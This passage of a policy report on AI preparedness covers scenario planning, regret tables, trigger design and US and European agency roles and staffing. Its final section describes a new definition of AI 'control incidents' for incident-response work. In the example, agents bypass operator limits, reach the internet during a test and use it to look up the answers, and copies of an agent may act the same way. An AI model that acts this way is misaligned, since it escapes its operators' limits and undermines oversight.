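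Slowing AI development makes sense if institutions would use the extra time, if few enough companies and countries are at the frontier to reach an agreement, and if each can check that the others are complying. Checking is the hardest part. The US government can't confirm where the most powerful chips are, so it would struggle to prove that nobody was using them for a forbidden project. A government that cheated would also gain most when everyone else complied.

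Ten more years would help a government only if it used them to train evaluators and repair its networks. Von der Leyen promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing, verification and early warning. She also promised to invite the leading AI companies to a meeting, but gave no date for it.

### Three methods for planning under disagreement

Planners test policies against scenarios, which are descriptions of how the future might unfold. They immediately adopt robust options, which are policies that do acceptably well in every plausible future, though they may not be the best in any. Some measures would be too costly or intrusive to take before the danger is clearer. Planners attach triggers to these, which are observable events, agreed in advance, that set off a planned response.

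People who disagree about where AI is going already agree on some robust options. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists gathered about 80 people from government, research and industry at the US Capitol. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that their estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely, but that they broadly supported "no-regrets" steps such as more planning and technical expertise in government. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, co-hosted and funded the event, so agreement among the participants is weak evidence of wider agreement by itself. Stronger evidence is that Narayanan and Kapoor, who start from very different assumptions, also want more technical expertise in government.

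People use the word "scenario" for several kinds of work. *AI 2027* follows one path in detail, with two endings, and aims to predict events accurately. *AI 2040* recommends a path for governments. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses scenarios to test policies. Its report *The future of AI* describes five futures, which differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control its development. A single detailed story is easier to remember and to check against events, but a policy that works in one story may fail in another.

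CFG's *AI Preparedness* (2026) applies these five futures to European policy. Seven CFG staff members scored more than 40 policies for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each scenario. They kept 20. These include hiring AI experts into government, creating a European research institution modelled on CERN, and the three policies in this table, which gives CFG's verdict on each:

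| Scenario | What happens | Special Compute Zones | AI cyber-defence | Hardening models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and open models spread | Valuable | Valuable | Critical |
| Big AI | The current pace continues and a few companies dominate | Essential | Essential | Less urgent |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete at the expense of safety | Critical | Critical | Essential |
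| Diplomacy | A serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international agreements | Important | Important | Helps joint safety work |
| Takeoff | AI fully automates its own research | Critical | Critical | Highly valuable |

### Three of the twenty options

In Special Compute Zones, governments approve sites for data centres in advance and companies go through a single permit process. Permits in Europe can take more than 48 months. CFG suggests using the sites of old coal plants, which often have grid connections of 500 to 1,000 megawatts. Private companies would pay for the data centres, so a government would lose little if AI progress slowed and nobody wanted to build. This makes the policy robust, because it leaves the expensive decision to investors, who can make it later with better information.

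But American orders also bind American companies' data centres in Europe, so a zone full of them would not have kept Claude Fable 5 running in June 2026. CFG accepts that data centres for defence and intelligence work may need European or public owners. Such ownership would require public money and remove much of the policy's financial appeal.

For AI cyber-defence, CFG proposes three levels of control. Europe would control every stage of the most sensitive systems, from training data to everyday use. It could adapt allied or open models for systems of moderate risk and buy ordinary commercial products for the rest. The plan would be useful even if AI stopped improving, because criminals already use AI. The top level is a hard choice because European models trail the frontier. A fully European system would be safe from a foreign cut-off, but it might miss flaws that an attacker's newer model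 can find. A badly configured defensive system would also become a target.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 7 July, a week after Washington lifted its controls on Fable 5. It offered mostly recommendations, and the Commission still relied on negotiated access to American models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*). Negotiating access is probably the quickest way to get good tools, but it leaves European defenders exposed to another order like the one in June.

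Hardening a model means making its safeguards more difficult to bypass or remove. This is hardest for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain the model to drop its safeguards. Researchers are trying to filter dangerous material out of training data, make models "unlearn" it, and build safeguards that survive retraining. CFG says these methods are at an early stage and that complete protection may be impossible. The "critical" rating therefore means that success would be very valuable, not that it is likely. A government could fund this research for years and get no useful results in any of the five futures.

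The four camps also disagree about hardening. Narayanan and Kapoor count unlearning and limits on retraining as forms of nonproliferation, which they believe usually makes society less resilient. So a policy can do well in all five of CFG's scenarios and still be unacceptable to people whose view of AI the scenarios don't fully represent.

CFG's ratings are a reasonable way to shorten a long list of policies, but they are less useful for choosing among the policies that remain. Compute zones and cyber-defence have identical ratings in every scenario, so the ratings don't help a finance minister who can afford only one of them. CFG's staff also wrote the scenarios and did the scoring, and CFG describes the scores as indicative. Its summary and conclusion give different lists of the six most urgent policies. The conclusion replaces the summary's recommendations to hire experts and harden models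 with simpler digital regulation and a stronger position in chips.

CFG warns governments not to pick policies individually from the list, because many depend on each other. A European CERN for AI, for example, would need the computing power that the zones are meant to attract. The scoring did not capture these links, so a policy that scored well as part of the package might be worth much less to a government that adopted it without the policies it depends on.

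### An illustrative regret table

A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it achieves than the best available plan for that future. The payoffs below are invented. The fast-only plan assumes rapid AI progress, the slow-only plan assumes gradual change, and the mixed plan includes parts of both.

| Plan | Payoff in a fast future | Payoff in a slow future | Regret in a fast future | Regret in a slow future | Maximum regret |
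|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-only | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Slow-only | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mixed plan is never the best, but it always comes within 2 of the best. A government that wants to minimize its maximum regret should choose it, and can do so without estimating how likely each future is. This is useful if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate AI risks properly. An insurer can count past car accidents, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

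A government that does trust its estimates can compare expected values instead. If *p* is the chance of the fast future, the expected values are:

- fast-only: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*
- slow-only: 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 8*p*
- mixed: 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 2*p*

The mixed plan beats the slow-only plan when *p*, the chance of fast progress, is above 20%, and beats the fast-only plan when *p* is below about 67%. A minister who puts *p* at 25% and a colleague who puts it at 60% should therefore both vote for the mixed plan, despite their disagreement about AI. Colleagues who put it at 10% and 80% would favor different plans and would still have to resolve their disagreement.

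This result depends on the payoffs. Suppose half-measures work badly, so the mixed plan achieves only 5 in the fast future and 3 in the slow one. Its maximum regret rises to 5, which is still the lowest of the three, so a minister who looked only at regret would choose it. But whatever the odds, another plan has a higher expected value. The slow-only plan is best when *p* is below 37.5%, and the fast-only plan is best when *p* is above it.

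The answer can also change if someone adds another future. In one such future, AI might improve so quickly that only the full fast-only programme is ready in time, with payoffs of 9 for fast-only, 0 for slow-only and 2 for mixed. The mixed plan's maximum regret then rises to 7, while the fast-only plan's stays at 6, so the fast-only plan now looks safest. So whoever draws up the list of futures has a lot of influence over the decision.

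The table also assumes that a government can combine parts of both plans. It can easily divide money between hospital cyber-security and new evaluators, but combining rules is much harder. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting powerful models might help to contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market, while promoting open models would do the reverse. A government can't publish a model's weights and also keep them from attackers. If the fast-only plan requires secrecy and the slow-only plan requires openness, there may be no way to combine them.

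### What makes a good trigger

When two policies conflict, a government can follow one until an agreed event triggers a switch to the other. Sometimes the switch works in only one direction. A government that has restricted open models can allow them later, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to be cautious about allowing the most capable open models, though waiting also does harm if defenders need them.

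A trigger has to be something people can observe and agree on. "The arrival of AGI" would not work as one because experts disagree about what AGI is. Participants at the Capitol event preferred signposts based on what AI can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods. These abilities matter more to national security than exam scores, but they are harder to measure.

Suppose a government had agreed in early 2026 to act once AI led a quarter of a leading company's research. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August would have met the condition, but the government would not have known until Anthropic published it in September. Opponents of the response could then have disputed the figure, because it was only one percentage point above the threshold and nobody outside the company had checked it. A better trigger would specify who measures the ability, how, and how often.

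Officials can fail to notice that AI has crossed a threshold if their measuring tool stops working, as METR's time horizon measure does above 16 hours. Fixed thresholds also go out of date, so CFG suggests raising the EU's training compute threshold and having experts review the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models every quarter.

American unemployment insurance shows how a badly designed trigger can fail. In a recession, states can extend payments automatically when unemployment is high and has risen compared with the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer rising, and states were about to lose the extra payments even though unemployment was still high. In 2010 Congress let states compare current unemployment with the previous three years instead. A trigger for AI incidents could also fail if it required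 each month to be worse than the last.

Governments can also avoid acting on a threshold by disputing whether it has been met. If a government had set a trigger at a time horizon of 300 minutes, METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 would have exceeded it, but officials who opposed acting could have cited the lower end of the confidence interval, 170 minutes.

Something similar happened during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The World Health Organization's rules for declaring a pandemic depended on how far a virus had spread, not on how severe it was. That May, several governments urged the organisation to consider severity before it moved to the highest alert level. It made that move on 11 June. The governments' objection was reasonable, since the outbreak proved less deadly than many had feared, but they raised it after the rules had begun to require something they didn't want.

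Someone also has to declare that a threshold has been met. In the American scheme for testing hacking ability, the director of the National Security Agency does this. A single official can decide quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. But the director works for a president who may not want to act. An independent panel would be harder to pressure, though it might lack access to secret evidence.

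One solution is to make the response automatic when the central estimate passes the threshold unless, within a fixed time, a named official publishes reasons for stopping it. This would require officials to justify inaction. They would also have less fear of being blamed for false alarms, because none of them would have chosen to raise the alarm. The rule suits mild responses, such as extra testing or a meeting with the banks, better than drastic ones, such as shutting down a company's models.

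### The proposal for a European AGI Preparedness Report

In December 2025 Negele and colleagues proposed that the president of the European Commission should commission an AGI Preparedness Report. It would address how Europe can benefit economically from AGI while staying sovereign, how it can prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability. The lead author would need technical credibility, the highest political standing, and an independent team. Ideally the team would finish within six months and present its findings to the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet.

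The proposed AGI report is modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which carried his authority as a former prime minister of Italy and head of the European Central Bank. This approach could make sense for AGI because the relevant powers are scattered across the Commission and 27 governments. The report could specify who makes which decisions and which AI capabilities Europe can buy instead of building. The short deadline is also sensible. CFG cites a Dutch advisory council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI and public values, which never mentioned large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

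The proposal by Negele and colleagues calls for recommendations based on assumptions that EU institutions and member states share, but people disagree about those assumptions when it comes to AGI. A report built around one expected date for AGI would quickly become outdated if that date were wrong. The report's team should test each recommendation against several futures and specify what would trigger the costly ones. A famous author also can't make governments act. Draghi called for a genuine savings and investment union, yet in 2026 CFG still listed a unified capital market among the most urgent tasks, with low political feasibility.

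There is no public sign that von der Leyen has commissioned the report. Its supporters discussed the idea in a February webinar, *Is Europe Prepared for AGI?* (Shamir, Negele and colleagues, 2026), and CFG turned some of the underlying research into its twenty options. Another group of experts wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) between May and September. They focused on guaranteed access to frontier AI, because a successful European project to build it would be extremely expensive. But no EU institution asked for or funded their work, so none has to respond to it.

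The closest official equivalent is a blueprint by Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI. The Commission appointed him on 3 June 2026, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare a inteligenței artificiale*. He had planned a report for March 2027 but presented the blueprint, with preliminary recommendations, on 30 November because AI was changing so quickly. It proposes ten initiatives, including raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. Snabe took just under six months, which suggests that the deadline for an AGI report was realistic. His blueprint answers part of the first question, on prosperity and sovereignty, but it concentrates on hospitals, factories and farms rather than on what Europe would do if AI upset the balance of power.

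Von der Leyen's statements show why someone needs to connect these subjects. In September she wanted to slow frontier AI development and said Europe did not need to build frontier models. At the presentation of Snabe's blueprint, she said Europe might be behind in building them and needed to speed up, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* reports that she cited the American restrictions of June and China's proposed export controls on model weights, and warned that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress at the mercy of others.

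Europe could pursue both aims, for example by catching up while supporting an international limit on the most dangerous research. But it would have to decide whether its own developers would accept that limit, and what to do if the United States and China refused. The Commission plans to review progress on Snabe's proposals in March 2027, which would be a natural time to commission the wider report.

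## Who in government is responsible, and whether it has the staff

A trigger is useful only if someone measures what it depends on and someone else has the authority to act. Governments need people for at least five jobs. Technical testers find out what models can do, intelligence officers find out what other countries are building, and long-range analysts consider what today's trends could mean in five or ten years. A coordinator settles disputes between ministries and makes sure that one of them acts. The legislature needs its own experts so that it doesn't depend on ministers and companies to tell it what a law should cover.

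### Who does what in five governments

| Function | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical testing | CAISSI; the NSA for hacking | AI Security Institute | AI Office | Cyberspace Administration | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Intelligence on foreign AI | Director of National Intelligence, CIA, NSA | GCHQ, Joint Intelligence Organisation | Intelligence and Situation Centre | Ministry of State Security | Communications Security Establishment |
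| Long-range assessment | Office of Net Assessment (ordered closed in 2025, with a plan to rebuild it) | Government Office for Science | Joint Research Centre | Development Research Center of the State Council | Policy Horizons Canada |
| Coordination | Super Intelligence Force | Technology secretary; Cabinet Office in a crisis | Commission, for the single market only | Central Science and Technology Commission | Privy Council Office |
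| Expertise for legislators | Congressional Research Service, Government Accountability Office | Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | European Parliamentary Research Service | Legislative Affairs Commission | Library of Parliament |

Britain has the simplest arrangement. The AI Security Institute is part of the department that makes AI policy, and it works with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But the institute has no legal power to demand models from companies, so they can stop submitting them.

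The EU can compel companies to hand over documents, but it has no spies of its own. Its intelligence centre analyses what national services choose to share. The Commission could therefore learn a lot about how a company protects its model without knowing that a foreign army was using the model.

Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to complete a security assessment and register before launch. American and British regulators have no equivalent power. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so a model could pass and still be good at designing pathogens. Chinese institutes that study more extreme risks formed an association in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but it is a network of researchers rather than a state testing agency. The Communist Party's science and technology commission ranks above the ministries,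 which should make coordination easier, though outsiders know little about how it works in practice.

Canada has a body for every function but very little money for testing. It set aside C$50 million over five years for its safety institute, which opened in November 2024. On C$10 million a year, the institute can't test every important model, so it has to specialise and rely on partners such as the British institute for the rest.

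### What the White House assigned in June 2026

After Claude Mythos, President Trump divided the US work among agencies through an executive order on 2 June and a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June.

| Body | Main duties | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches | 2 July |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA together | Build the classified hacking benchmark and the voluntary scheme for early access | 1 August |
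| NSA | Decide which models count as "covered"; help companies protect their models from theft and copying | 3 October for the company partnerships |
| CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency | Issue binding orders to federal agencies; help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | 2 July |
| Director of National Intelligence | Give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI | None |
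| Office of Personnel Management | Expand cybersecurity hiring; start work on a reserve of outside AI experts | 1 August for hiring; 3 October for the reserve |

The civilian testing centre, then called CAISI, received no task of its own. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has to be consulted about the benchmark and the voluntary scheme, and according to Horizon the memorandum doesn't mention the Commerce Department. Yet the previous November, CNAS had recommended that the centre lead all federal agencies on AI risk. The centre already had agreements with the main developers and a mandate to test for biological as well as cyber dangers.

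Treasury was a surprising choice to run the clearinghouse. Mondaq reports criticism that neither AI nor cybersecurity is among Treasury's core competencies. The case for Treasury is that it has long been responsible for protecting banks, has an office that shares threat information with them, and had a secretary, Scott Bessent, who was pushing for faster action. An energetic secretary can get more done than a better-qualified agency with little influence. But the clearinghouse also has to serve water companies and hospitals, which Treasury knows much less well, and Bessent's successor may not care about AI.

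The documents also leave out the Commerce Department, which was the first agency to act. Ten days after the order, it used export controls, which neither document mentions, to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5. An official who had read both documents carefully would have expected a different agency to make that decision.

Cyber agencies dominate the list because Mythos was good at hacking. Horizon notes that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a comparable shock in biology soon, though many people doubt this. If he is right, health agencies and the national laboratories would have to lead, but the June order gives them no role. The order would be more durable if it specified who takes charge when a model is dangerous for reasons other than hacking.

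### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump created a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton chairs the group, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth as members too.

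Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That gave it 120 days to report to the president, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The group will also look at sectors including energy, agriculture, water and emergency services. This remit is much wider than the one in the June order, and four months is a short time to cover it.

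At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a separate study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. David Sacks, who reportedly helped to delay the executive order in May, co-chairs the council and is also an outside participant in the task force. The investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sit on the council too. They know the industry well, but they would lose money if the government restricted it. Critics would therefore reasonably want a second opinion if the study found few serious risks, though a finding of serious risks would be hard to dismiss as alarmist.

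The leaders have split the work, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September, while Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

In the latest public step, on 3 December, officials met representatives of six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have independent board committees review their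 compliance. Both deadlines fall before the task force reports, so the companies are due to set their own minimum standards before the government has said what standards it thinks advanced models need.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. A law firm writing in the National Law Review says the task force will coordinate the department's AI cases and act as its main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. That should stop two offices from pursuing the same company with different theories, but the firm expects it could also slow investigations.

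Democrats in Congress doubt that the task force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Its leaders also have other demanding jobs. Clayton, for example, oversees 18 intelligence organisations, so he would be very busy in a crisis over Taiwan.

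Still, the task force fills a gap. Before October, nobody below the president clearly had the authority to settle disputes about AI between Treasury, Commerce and the Pentagon. Creating an office by statute might have taken years, whereas the task force met within two weeks. A good test of its authority will be whether Commerce has to consult it before issuing another order like the one against Fable 5.

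Clayton has said he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to risk management at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair. Both bodies talk to firms constantly, but they can also compel firms to act, and nobody can do that under the accord.

### Should an intelligence agency test the models?

Putting the NSA in charge of deciding which AI models are dangerously good at hacking has several advantages. It employs some of the government's most skilled hackers, who know which flaws foreign attackers look for and which defences those attackers can already beat. It can test models against a copy of a classified network, which a civilian office without cleared staff could not do. It also has long experience of keeping secrets, and a company may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model to people who face prison for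 leaking it.

The government can't make some judgements well without such people. In December the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The public has to take that on trust, as would any company whose business depends on encryption, but a codebreaking agency is better placed than most to know.

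Trust is also the main weakness of the arrangement, because the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and its director also commands the military's hackers. If a model can find thousands of software flaws, the same official has to consider both the danger to American computers and the chance to break into foreign ones. This conflict has done damage before. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for years without telling the company. Hackers then stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. Criminals and states used it in 2017, including in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

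The NSA has also damaged the reputation of a civilian partner, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2006 NIST approved an NSA-promoted method for generating random numbers. Leaked documents in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into the method, and NIST told people to stop using it. Foreign governments that remember this may not accept an NSA finding that an American model is safe or that a Chinese one isn't.

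The NSA's narrow expertise is a separate problem. The agency has no special knowledge of how a virus spreads or why a model might deceive its developer. Some of that expertise is in the Energy Department's laboratories. Three of them design nuclear weapons and also have classified facilities for work on chemical and biological threats. The department can handle secrets as intelligence agencies do, and in 2024 it and Anthropic ran the first test of a frontier model in a Top Secret setting.

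OpenAI and others in the industry have argued for a civilian evaluator. They have an interest in the outcome, since a small civilian office that relies on voluntary access is easier to refuse than the Pentagon, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. Moving the work to a civilian office would not by itself make it independent. The commerce secretary serves the president just as the NSA's director does, and the civilian centre has stopped publishing research. Independence depends more on whether someone can fire the evaluators for an unwelcome result and whether they have to publish their findings.

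The two kinds of agency could share the work. The NSA and the laboratories would run the tests that require classified information, and a civilian centre with some security-cleared staff would run the others, compare all the results and publish as much as it safely could. They already share some of it, since the NSA's AI Security Center works with the civilian centre on evaluations. Britain has gone further. Its cyber-security centre is part of GCHQ but publishes advice for ordinary companies, and the AI Security Institute publishes test results under its own name. In the United States, a smaller change than creating a new agency would be to amend the order so that the civilian centre has a formal share in the decision about covered models, instead of Commerce only being consulted.

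### Too few people

CISA has lost about a third of its staff in a year. According to Horizon, in June 2026 it was on its third acting director and had not recently had a Senate-confirmed one. It still had to help build the benchmark and issue orders to every civilian agency. One order, already issued, requires agencies to deal with the most dangerous software flaws within three days.

A few lawyers and engineers can issue such an order. Helping a rural hospital follow similar advice takes far more people, because someone has to find out which machines the hospital has, test the patch and restart equipment that patients depend on. CISA can probably still write orders and advice, but the cuts have a greater effect on its visits and phone support, which small organisations need most.

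Other American offices are small too. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order, has a few dozen staff and lost some of its AI specialists around the time the order appeared. Some agencies with important tasks have at most a handful of people working on AI full time. In offices this small, a single good recruit can make a visible difference.

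The British government put £100 million into the AI Security Institute's forerunner in 2023. The EU AI Office started with about €46 million, less than half as much, and the Commission planned for a staff of about 140. Congress provided around $10 million for the American centre in 2024. These sums cover different periods and different jobs, so the ratios are only a rough guide. If anything, they understate the gap between Britain and the EU, because the British institute mostly does research and testing, while the AI Office also has to enforce a law, answer companies' lawyers, read the replies to its August requests for information and promote the use of AI.

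Pay makes recruitment harder everywhere. Pay for most American civil servants was normally capped at about $195,000 in 2025, while experienced researchers at frontier companies can earn several times that, much of it in shares. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but well below what the companies offer. It has still hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers will accept less money for work they find interesting and important, and testing unreleased models is part of what makes the work interesting. If OpenAI and Anthropic stop submitting those models, the institute could lose recruits as well as information about them.

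Security clearance delays take longer to fix than salaries. In the United States, getting the highest level of clearance can take a year or more and often involves a polygraph test. An evaluator who applied on the day Anthropic announced Mythos might still be waiting after two or three newer generations of models had replaced it. Many jobs at the civilian centre, the Energy Department and parts of Treasury don't need a clearance, which is a practical reason to leave as much testing as possible unclassified.

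### Experts on call

Even a well-staffed agency would need help in an emergency. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, proposes ways to bring outside specialists into the American government within days or weeks. Surge capacity means the experts and resources that a government can call in that quickly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, produced the report with Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI.

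It identifies three promising current ways to hire such people, each with a serious gap. An exchange programme under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow someone and share the cost with the employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Agencies can appoint people from companies as experts or consultants, but these appointees mustn't do work that regular staff already do. Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work, but offer no way to share the cost. All three routinely take three to six months.

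If Commerce had used one of them on 12 June 2026 to hire a specialist who could check the Fable 5 jailbreak, she would have started between mid-September and mid-December, after the government had lifted the controls on 30 June.

Security clearances add further delay, and only American citizens can get them, which rules out many AI researchers in the United States. Past drug use may disqualify others. Conflict-of-interest rules are a more awkward obstacle, because researchers often own shares or options in their employer and won't sell them to spend a few weeks in government.

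O’Brien and colleagues recommend six steps:

1. Each agency lists the AI security experts it already employs, with their skills and clearances.
2. The government creates a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of outside experts whom it has vetted and cleared in advance.
3. Agencies add crisis clauses to existing contracts and pay some experts a retainer, so that they can start at once.
4. Congress or the personnel office creates a hiring route for AI emergencies, or Congress opens the exchange programme to private companies.
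5. Agencies speed up clearances, for example by accepting each other's checks and granting more interim ones.
6. Agencies hire recruiters who can tell a good AI specialist from a plausible one.

The list of existing staff should come first because it costs little and could save an agency from searching outside for someone it already employs. The corps is the most ambitious step and, according to the report, the only one that might meet the need by itself. Its members would train together, serve for short periods, and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology could run it.

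The report's better argument for a reserve is that expertise in AI goes out of date quickly, and people who work on the newest models every day will know things that permanent officials no longer learn. It also argues that hiring hundreds of permanent specialists at private-sector salaries would be prohibitively expensive, which is doubtful. Three hundred people at $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, less than 0.02% of the American defence budget. The real obstacles to hiring them are the legal ceilings on pay, which the report also mentions, and the resentment that such salaries would cause among other civil servants.

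Conflicts of interest would limit the corps most in the crises where the government needed it most. Suppose it had 200 members, of whom 120 worked for frontier AI companies. If a crisis involved one company's model, its employees would have a reason to defend it, and its rivals' employees would gain from a harsh decision. Officials might have to exclude all 120, leaving 80. If half of those had the wrong speciality, only 40 would remain for the whole government, with nobody to spare for a second crisis. A sensible rule would let company employees explain and test AI models but exclude them from decisions about how to treat a particular company.

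NSPM-11 adopted part of this idea. The White House told the personnel office to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government by 3 October 2026. The memorandum describes the reserve in a single sentence, which doesn't specify how many members it should have, who may call them up, whether they get clearances in advance, or what protects their jobs while they serve. The personnel office only had to "initiate efforts" by the deadline, so it could comply without recruiting anyone. The reserve, like everything else in the memorandum, depends on Congress for funding.

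Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve novel and untested, and lists clearances among its practical problems. It also describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic under which cleared AI specialists help evaluate and harden commercial models. These specialists may be the government's quickest source of experts, since they are already inside, but the arrangement would not help much in a dispute with Anthropic.

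The government should judge the reserve by how quickly its members can start work, which it could measure cheaply. The personnel office could call ten members without notice, ask them to examine a suspicious model, and record how many hours pass before the first one has a badge, a computer and legal permission to look. If this takes several weeks, the reserve isn't ready for an emergency. The government also needs permanent staff who can notice the problem, know which expert to call and understand the expert's answer.

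The personnel office is recruiting about 1,000 technologists for fixed periods in government through another programme, Tech Force. It is better suited to filling vacancies at CISA than to responding to emergencies, and the June order directed some of its hiring towards cybersecurity. Because Kupor runs both programmes and is a vice chair of the task force, he is well placed to find out which agencies are short-staffed and send recruits there.

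### The foresight offices that Washington closed

Congress once had its own experts on new technology at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A committee could ask the office for a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, decided whether to approve the request. Staff then worked with an outside panel that usually included people on several sides of the question. The study set out the options and their likely consequences, and left the choice to Congress.

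The office produced about 750 studies with some 140 permanent staff and a budget of around $20 million a year. In 1988 it warned that the software for Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme might fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Few members of Congress could have identified this risk themselves, and the Pentagon had little reason to tell them about it.

The new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 as part of a drive to cut spending. Critics fairly complained that a major study could take up to two years. A study of frontier AI that took that long would describe models no longer in use. But a permanent staff that has already spent two years on a subject can also brief a committee in a week. Congress now relies on the Congressional Research Service and on a technology team that the Government Accountability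 Office set up in 2019. The British and European parliaments still have the technology assessment offices they created in the 1980s, partly on the American model.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared the strengths and weaknesses of the United States and its rivals over decades, including how each side saw the other. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, stayed until 2015. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and its staff reassigned, and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his department's priorities. Senator Chuck Grassley had already complained for years that the office wasted money on contracts of little value. A rebuilt office could spend its money better, but the people who knew its earlier work may not come back.

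That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced the end of the group that wrote *Global Trends*, a public report on the world's future published every four years. She said the group had pursued a political agenda and that its latest draft violated professional standards. Her successor no longer has the staff who looked furthest ahead, but still has to judge how AI will change the world.

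Some legislators want to rebuild a small part of this capacity. An amendment to a defence bill, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would create a cell in the Pentagon's AI office to monitor how close China and other adversaries are to AGI. The cell would be useful, especially if it also studied how the Chinese government sees American progress, which analysts could not learn by counting Chinese chips and models.

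## Responding to an AI incident, at home and between rival states

When an AI agent breaks into somebody else's computers, officials first have to decide what kind of event it is, because that determines who takes charge and whom they must tell. American law already defined a cybersecurity incident, but that definition didn't distinguish an attack by hackers from the actions of an AI system that nobody had told to attack. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition that makes this distinction in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of voluntary recommendations for companies that train and test AI agents.

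### What counts as an incident

A "control incident" occurs when one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that bypass limits the operator set to define the task or keep people in control. The limits can be implicit, and the incident need not harm anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" falls short of an incident but creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. For example, an agent might discover during a test that it can reach the internet, which its operator had meant to prevent. This is a near-miss if the agent carries on with its task, but probably a control incident if it uses the connection to look for the answers, even if it damages nothing.

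A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a computer system or the information on it, and a control incident by its source, which is an AI system. An agent that breaks into a bank's computers has caused both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment, moves a machine or writes to strangers may have caused only a control incident. In the first hour after an ordinary break-in, responders look for what the intruder touched. After a control incident, they also need to find out whether other copies of the agent are doing the same thing, but the operator may be able to switch all the copies off.

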